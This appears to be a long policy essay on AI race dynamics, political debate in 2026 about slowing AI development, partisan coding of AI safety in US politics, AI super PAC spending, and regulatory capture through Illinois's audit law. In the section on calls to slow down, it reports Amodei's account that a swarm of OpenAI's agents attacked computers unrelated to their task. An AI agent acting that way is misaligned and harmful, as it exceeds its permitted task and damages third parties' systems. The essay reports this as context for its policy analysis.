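Suppose three teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and *μ* is still 1. They value winning at 10, losing at 0 and disaster at −10, so enmity is 0.5 and the risk is 33%. A warning then convinces them that winning is worth 30. If they take nothing else from it, enmity rises to 0.75 and the risk to 56%. If the warning also convinces them that a disaster would be as bad as −50, enmity falls to 0.375 and the risk to 11%. If it also brings in a fourth team, the risk returns to 33%. Whether a warning backfires in this model depends on whether people believe what it implies about the danger as well as the prize, and on how many new competitors it attracts.

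Advocates can also try to narrow the gap in payoff between winning and losing the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to one such proposal, in which developers promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits.

Another common demand is for companies to disclose what their systems can do. Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to count against disclosure, but a newer model supports it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The companies in that model choose their speed over time, so each has to know whether the other is still holding back. Disclosure may therefore help to end a race if the companies can reach an agreement, but make it more dangerous if they can't.

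A developer who fully accepts a warning about AI may still cut corners because a competitor is doing so. In the simulated race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players' appetite for risk alone could not explain their unsafe choices, which came partly from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind.

### Race rhetoric between states

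American officials were talking about AI as a race well before 2026. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and justified the plan by the economic and military benefits of leading in AI.

The language has since become stronger. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter". The article applies these remarks to a two-player race model developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The remarks imply the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least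 room for an agreement that both sides would rationally accept.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that secrecy would hinder public debate. The paper also suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

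It is much less clear that safety advocates caused any of this. These officials cited rivalry with China and the benefits of winning as their reasons. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", so fear can hardly be his reason for racing. He may have accepted the claim that AI will be immensely powerful while rejecting the claim that it is dangerous, which is the worst case in the example above. But he could have got the first claim from any AI company's marketing.

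Bessent's reasoning is closer to what critics of advocacy fear, because it treats the danger of AI as a reason to go faster. In November 2026 he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he was talking about attacks that he said were already happening, which officials would have noticed without help from campaigners.

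Landau-Taylor predicted that if the US government became convinced of AI's importance, it would take over the research, probably through the military. Private companies still build the leading American systems, and the government has concentrated on restricting China's access to advanced chips.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Some warnings in 2026 asked for a way to slow the race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement published in July. According to one later count, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories thought automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a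 slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

John Schulman, who had led the ChatGPT team, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A warning could plausibly slow a race in this way. In one version of the KU Leuven model, both sides would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. A public statement can ease that fear by showing each company that its competitors' staff share it.

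In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress in capabilities. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

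Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of powerful ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. He attributed his change of mind to events, so it is weak evidence that years of warnings had worked.

The essay had quick effects inside the industry. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Amodei's Race to the Top predicts this sort of imitation. By December, however, Mowshowitz thought neither company had given evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

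In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself. A company in the lead can gain from an agreement that slows everyone down, although that does not make the agreement bad.

Governments were less receptive. Trump refused to slow down and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In China, the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had made this response more likely, because he also wanted tighter controls on chips going to China and stronger protection against theft of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps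 to pace AI development*. A proposal to slow down together is harder to trust when it comes with measures to keep the other side behind. The New Indian Express makes a similar criticism using the KU Leuven model, in which a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it runs short of chips.

Two weeks after the essay, the United States and China nevertheless agreed to talk. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's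 lead, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump said AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching, a milder position than calling the fear a hoax, but he opposed any international rules that would "control or stifle" it. On 16 November, just before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

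In his second essay, also from November, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In December, Rodriguez (2026) was still asking in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* why nobody had slowed down when two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. OpenAI had paused some training that year, but she explains that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

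So far, the warnings of 2026 have been followed by talks, promises and some outside scrutiny, but no binding limit on the pace of development. It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. The summer's incidents would have alarmed people anyway, and might have led Trump and Xi to set up an incident channel even without the warnings. There is also little sign that the warnings made the race worse, since Trump already wanted to win it before Amodei wrote his warning.

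Trump's refusal rests on the assumption that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American work closely. Chinese laboratories learn from American models, published techniques and efficiency gains that others have already tested. If the estimate is right, this removes about half of the lead the United States would otherwise have, and Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down.

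## Partisan coding of AI safety in United States politics

Partisan coding happens when people come to see a position as belonging to one political party. Trump's refusal to slow AI down sets government policy, and it also shows his supporters what position a loyal Republican takes. If Americans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republican politicians might reject rules they would otherwise accept. Advocates who helped create that impression could leave the country with weaker rules than if they had done nothing.

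### How an issue becomes partisan

Most people have little time to study policy, so they take their lead from politicians they already trust. Political scientists call this cue-taking. Cohen (2003), in *Party over Policy*, gave American students descriptions of a welfare programme, some generous and some harsh. Students who knew nothing about the parties' positions preferred the version that fitted their own ideology. When Cohen told students which party supported the programme, liberals backed even the harsh version if Democrats did, and conservatives backed the generous one if Republicans did. They mostly believed the policy's content had decided their view.

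Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, explains when cues from party leaders divide the public. When the leaders agree, people who follow politics closely move towards the shared position. When the leaders disagree, these people move apart, because they are the most likely to know their party's position. Donors and campaign groups add to the division by rewarding politicians who choose a side, which makes compromise politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a tax on carbon emissions, lost his party's primary in 2010, which he attributed partly to his views on climate change.

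Climate change became a partisan issue over time. In 1992 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the United Nations climate treaty. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any new agreement that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) uses Gallup polls to track public opinion. In the late 1990s about half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

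Fossil fuel companies and conservative donors funded organisations that disputed the science, which helps to explain the Republican side of this gap. Merkley and Stecula (2021) found another cause in *Party Cues in the News*, an analysis of decades of news coverage. The coverage carried more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and Republican voters seem to have reacted against the Democratic messages. A famous Democrat such as Al Gore could win attention for the cause while putting Republicans off it. If AI works the same way, enthusiastic support from one party may be enough to drive the other party's voters away.

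AI differs from climate change in ways that might slow the partisan coding of AI safety. Oil companies had a common interest in avoiding limits on emissions, whereas AI companies and their leaders fund both sides of the argument over regulation. The populist right has never shown much support for climate policy, but it includes some of the loudest critics of AI companies.

### What voters in each party think

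Worry about AI, support for new rules, and trust in either party to write those rules are separate attitudes, so a poll that measures one is poor evidence about the others.

Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June. Counting independents who leaned towards each party, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The Democratic figure had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while the Republican figure had fallen nine points since 2023. If these trends continue, Democrats may become more concerned than Republicans, so the result is weaker evidence of a lasting consensus than it looks. Worry has probably grown since then. In a September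 2026 survey of more than 7,000 adults, NBC News (2026) found that 70% were more worried than excited about AI.

Support for AI regulation is also broad. In an April 2025 national poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). Party made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age, income and ideology. In a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public interest first and 19% said promoting innovation, with little difference between the parties.

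Questions about the speed of AI divide Democrats and Republicans more. A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. But most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important.

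The data centres that AI companies need divide the parties about as much. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building one in their community.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
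| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation should put the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| Pew Research Center, March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |
| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half |
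| The Conversation, August 2026 | Oppose data centres in their community | 76% | 52% |

The questions differ too much to show a trend, so the first and sixth rows don't prove that the parties moved more than 20 points apart in 15 months. But the gaps are largest on subjects where party leaders have taken opposing positions. Trump has promoted data centres and refused to slow down, while many Democrats have campaigned against them. No leading politician in either party favours losing control of AI, and voters in both parties agree on that issue.

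Zaller's account would predict this, but another possible explanation is that Republicans care more about competing with other countries, whatever Trump says. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A Politico poll summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were divided on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

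Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In mid-September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage on handling AI, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Such results are unstable, perhaps because about four in ten adults trust neither party and nearly two in ten trust both equally, as the AP-NORC poll found. The March 2025 question in the table, on trust in government, went to 3,605 adults two months after Trump returned to office, so the answers may reflect views of him as much as views of AI.

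A policy can also fail even when most voters support it. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks won only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In July 2025, senators from both parties voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. According to Eichen and colleagues, a state that passed such a law would have lost access to $500 million in federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht attributes the vote to popular opposition, which reached senators through figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn.

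The margin of the Senate vote to remove the moratorium overstates how much senators agreed about AI safety. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was going to fail anyway. Senators could also oppose it for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a belief that the federal government should leave the states alone. The 95–0 climate vote of 1997 also united senators with very different views, and the parties still split on climate afterwards.

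By November 2025, the proposal to block state AI laws had returned, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found Republicans openly divided over it. Trump wanted to stop state rules that could slow the industry, while Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, insisted that states keep the right to make them. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of the administration's AI policy on Trump's technology adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks. Toscano thought Sacks's interests conflicted with those of Trump's voters.

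Sacks had often attacked effective altruists and AI safety advocates. In another essay, Leicht calls them an odd target because they like technology more than most other critics of AI do. He suggests that Sacks attacks them because it is politically safe. No Republican senator identifies with AI safety, so nobody in Trump's coalition has to defend it. Dismissing fears about jobs or children's mental health in the same way would start a fight with powerful Republicans. Leicht also blames the safety movement for overreaching and for making some hasty political alliances. If he is right about Sacks, the attacks are partly a result of the movement having so few Republican allies, and they could make it harder to gain any.

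### The rival political funds

Two networks of super PACs have given politicians further reasons to take sides. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future, which favors light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with money from investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and favors stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Both networks support candidates from both parties, and a Democrat and a Republican lead Public First.

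Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who opposed its industry and help those who might be useful. Leicht doubted that this would work for AI. Politicians lost nothing by giving Fairshake what it wanted because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, but many care about AI. A candidate can therefore win support by complaining that technology companies are targeting them.

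The funds' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. He was far from the favourite when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and Weigel thought the attack had helped him. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost in June, but his opponents then lost support from donors. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

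In the November 2026 midterm elections, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates (59%) won. The group says it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published these figures, with two of its races still undecided.

It would be wrong to conclude that Leading the Future was more influential. A fund's effect on who gets elected is the difference it makes to each candidate's chance of winning, added up over every race:

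effect = (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)

Here p is a candidate's chance of winning with the fund's support, and q is the chance without it. If q was 95% for 40 of the 48 candidates and 40% for the other eight, then on average 38 + 3.2 = 41.2 of them would have won without the fund's support, almost exactly the number who did win.

Those probabilities are invented, but Leading the Future did choose many safe seats. A week before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, relaying a WIRED report. The network spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator defending a seat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost.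 Public First's lower success rate may only mean that it chose harder races.

The number of races a fund wins is an incomplete measure of its influence, because winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. A fund can also influence politicians it never spends money on, if they keep quiet about AI for fear of being targeted as Bores was. A fund that wants to block legislation has an easier job than one that wants to pass it, because a bill has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto.

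### The case against building a popular movement

Safety advocates disagree about whether to mobilise the public. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that an organised effort to create a mass movement would probably do more harm than good. He wrote it shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while the campaign group PauseAI was growing.

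He argues in part that the right policies keep changing. A movement that had demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model, would now be asking for something unworkable. A small group of experts can change its demands, but members of a mass movement may regard a change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move on from seatbelts to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, whereas supporters of AI safety cannot see the risk of extinction fall.

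Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Arguments about losing control of AI have never attracted a mass following by themselves, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big companies, which are easier issues to campaign on. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that don't address the dangers that concerned its founders.

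Leicht's most original point concerns astroturfing, which means paying for a campaign that is supposed to look spontaneous. When 5,000 people ring a politician's office, the politician cares mainly about what the calls suggest about everybody else. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that voters care about AI, and expects a large number of calls 80% of the time if they do and 10% of the time if they don't. When the calls arrive, the senator should raise that 50% estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. But if the calls would arrive 60% of the time even without public concern, because professional organisers can produce them, the estimate should rise only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Paid organisers can therefore make calls from people who would have rung anyway less convincing. He thinks the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to the public opposition in 2025 because it was so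 obviously genuine.

Finally, he worries that protests could hurt the experts who advise governments. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two apart. AI safety has few funders, so many people would assume that the protesters and the experts were part of the same operation.

Some readers were angry about Leicht's essay because they thought people had a right to campaign about a threat to their families, and that politicians would do nothing until they did. Leicht replied that he objected to deliberately engineering a movement and did not want to keep anyone out of the debate. An engineered movement is hard to distinguish from a genuine one in practice, since trade unions and civil rights groups also employed organisers, and their members' grievances were real. Another reader doubted that a movement needs fixed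 demands, because British campaigners for leaving the European Union moved on to new demands after they won. But he agreed with Leicht that campaigning this way does not produce good policy.

The astroturfing argument has become weaker since Leicht made it. Senators no longer have to infer public opinion from phone calls, because two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. According to The Conversation, restrictions on data centres won 40 of 41 local and state votes. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Even so, a few safety donors cannot account for all of these results.

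Leicht's warning about other causes has held up better. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used extinction risk as one more charge against billionaires, attacking "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product could wipe out humanity. Leicht was also right that opponents would use guilt by association. Josh Vlasto, Leading the Future's spokesman, told Weigel that Bores was doing the bidding of effective altruists. One primary is not enough to tell whether the accusation lost Bores any votes.

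### Laws that one party passes alone

Partisan support also has advantages. A party that adopts a cause gives it votes, money and a place on the agenda, whereas politicians may praise a bipartisan idea and then forget about it. Bores, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote three of the best-known state AI laws, are all Democrats from states where their party controls the legislature. Wiener and Rutinel won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

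Federal law is harder for one party to change. Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt told reporters after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. In 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without any Republican votes by using a special procedure for budget bills that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Most AI safety rules would not qualify for that procedure.

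When one party passes a law alone, the other may later repeal it. In 2025 Republicans ended many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy tax credits early, in the same bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. The Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law that Democrats passed alone in 2010, survived Republican repeal attempts, partly because millions of people had come to rely on it. AI safety rules would have fewer such defenders, because people rarely know that a rule has saved them from a disaster.

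Whether advocates should pursue a partisan law depends partly on how soon dangerous AI arrives. If a bipartisan law has a 30% chance of passing and a 90% chance of then lasting ten years, it has a 27% chance of being in force at the end of that time. A partisan law with a 50% chance of passing and a 50% chance of lasting has a 25% chance, so the bipartisan law is slightly better over ten years. Someone who expects the main danger within three years, before the other party has had much chance to repeal anything, would prefer the partisan law because it is more likely to pass.

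Persuading one party to support AI safety could still backfire if the other party responded by weakening existing rules. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have weakened state AI laws, and it failed because Republicans did not yet treat opposition to AI rules as a test of party loyalty.

### How much of the coding comes from safety advocates

Safety advocates have contributed to some of the partisan coding of AI safety. Many welcomed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The order also covered discrimination and workers' rights, so Republicans may have objected to those parts rather than to the safety tests. Sam Bankman-Fried,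 the chief executive of FTX and a major donor to effective altruism, was also one of the largest donors to Democratic campaigns in 2022.

But data centres mattered more than AI safety in the 2026 campaign. More than half of voters called them a major factor in their decision, according to the exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). When The Conversation's survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, and that figure includes people with no particular fear of losing control of AI.

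Wealthy donors did much to associate the industry with Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned against data centres and beat Republican incumbents. Democrats readily attack billionaires, and they could have campaigned on electricity bills, jobs and Trump's friends in Silicon Valley even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

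The data centre issue may not have won Democrats many votes. In The Conversation's survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked had done so, as the research on cue-taking would suggest. In the CBS exit poll, most people who had voted for Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area.

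The safety movement is therefore probably responsible for only a small part of the partisan divide over AI companies in general. It could be more responsible for any divide over the rules that safety advocates care most about, such as mandatory tests of the most capable models, because few other people campaign for them. Voters may not separate the two issues. CBS News found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres, so a party's position on one issue could easily become its position on the other.

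The election gave Republicans a reason to change their message on AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China had not worked where the party needed it. Brad Carson, Public First's Democratic co-leader, expects politicians in both parties to be more critical of technology companies by 2028. Democrats plan to use their new power to investigate those companies, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas executives would receive. If Trump defends the companies, Republican voters will get a much clearer cue about AI than they have had so far.

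## Regulatory capture and rules that do harm

Advocates can get a law passed and still leave people less safe. A weak law may change little while persuading politicians that they have dealt with the problem. A law that is expensive to comply with may drive out smaller companies and leave a few large ones in control of the technology. A law can also regulate the wrong thing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill in California in 2024, he said it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

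Lawmakers can make mistakes like these by themselves, but in regulatory capture, the rules go wrong because they come to serve the industry they were meant to restrain. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly than the usual picture of big companies asking for strict rules that keep competitors out. Under its definition, a policy is capture if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This includes lobbying that guts a good law, but not lobbying that leads to one.

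*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a new technology may instead expose people to regulatory capture. The risk is especially high for AI because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than their regulators. Officials who realise they lack expertise ask for help from people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the companies. Safety advocates may add to the problem because they often urge lawmakers to hurry.

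### How companies influence the rules

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, including one group interview, with AI policy experts. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

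Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews chose agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions politicians discuss. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or they publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for laws. One expert thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's had this effect. An advocate who promotes a company's policy as a model for legislation may be helping the company write its own rules.

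Lobbying came second, with 13 interviews. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members were with industry.

In ten interviews, participants raised companies' influence over academics, who often depend on them for money and computing power. In nine, participants raised control of information. Companies can withhold facts a regulator would need, as OpenAI did when it published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and they can choose flattering examples to share. In seven, participants mentioned politicians' deference to technical experts and famous executives, and in seven they mentioned influence over the media.

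Experts disagreed about how much it matters that staff move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company. Some experts expected more such moves once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would pay well for the people who wrote them.

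Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. The use of regulation to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said AI companies had no reason to build barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, because chatbots are now a large business. Most experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, but there was little such policy at the time.

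The interviews are evidence of what well-placed people believed, but they can't measure how far any channel changed a law. A newer study has the same limitation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of industry influence in news articles published around large AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, and it compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. All of these are arguments for fewer rules, which fits what the experts feared in 2024. But a list of methods satisfies only one of Wei and colleagues' two conditions, because it doesn't establish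 that the resulting policies were bad for the public.

### Costs that only large companies can bear

A rule that costs every company the same amount can benefit large companies even if they never lobbied for it. If complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year, that is 50% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 million a year, 2% for one that brings in $500 million, and 0.02% for one that brings in $50 billion.

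Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and recent American laws do. If the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, the smallest company in the example pays nothing. A challenger that has just crossed the threshold still pays 2% of its revenue, a hundred times the percentage the market leader pays, but that is unlikely to decide who survives in this industry. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

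*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry, which would each have a reason to influence a powerful regulator. The result could be rules that protect these groups from useful AI products and do nothing about catastrophic risk.

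### Illinois's audit law

Illinois is a good test of the regulatory capture charge because the companies being regulated supported the law, Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and have an independent auditor check every year that they are following it. New York requires only one audit, when a company first becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

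CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, and that Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, backed its compulsory audits. TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

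Lawmakers kept the audits but amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' confidential information. Lawmakers also delayed the start date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. Those are the two changes that most obviously help the companies, but CBS News does not report who asked for them. The House passed the bill 110–0.

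This doesn't look like an attempt to shut out competitors. The law spares small companies, and it goes further than the laws in California and New York despite TechNet's objections.

It is easier to argue that the law is too weak. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, so a company can pass by promising little. The plan has to cover certain subjects, such as computer security and the level of risk at which the company will act, but the company decides most of its content. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought large companies might want this kind of law because it would make their existing practices a legal requirement, so they would avoid new spending while their competitors had to catch up. The largest penalty, $3 million per violation, is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company at the threshold and a much smaller share for the leaders. Postponing the main duties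 by a year is also a real loss if dangerous AI is close.

A weak law could leave people worse off than no law if politicians relaxed because companies were passing their audits, or if it took the place of a stronger law. The risk of displacing a stronger law is greater here than with an ordinary state law. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market, so the weaknesses in their similar laws could become part of a national standard.

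### Audits in California and at the White House

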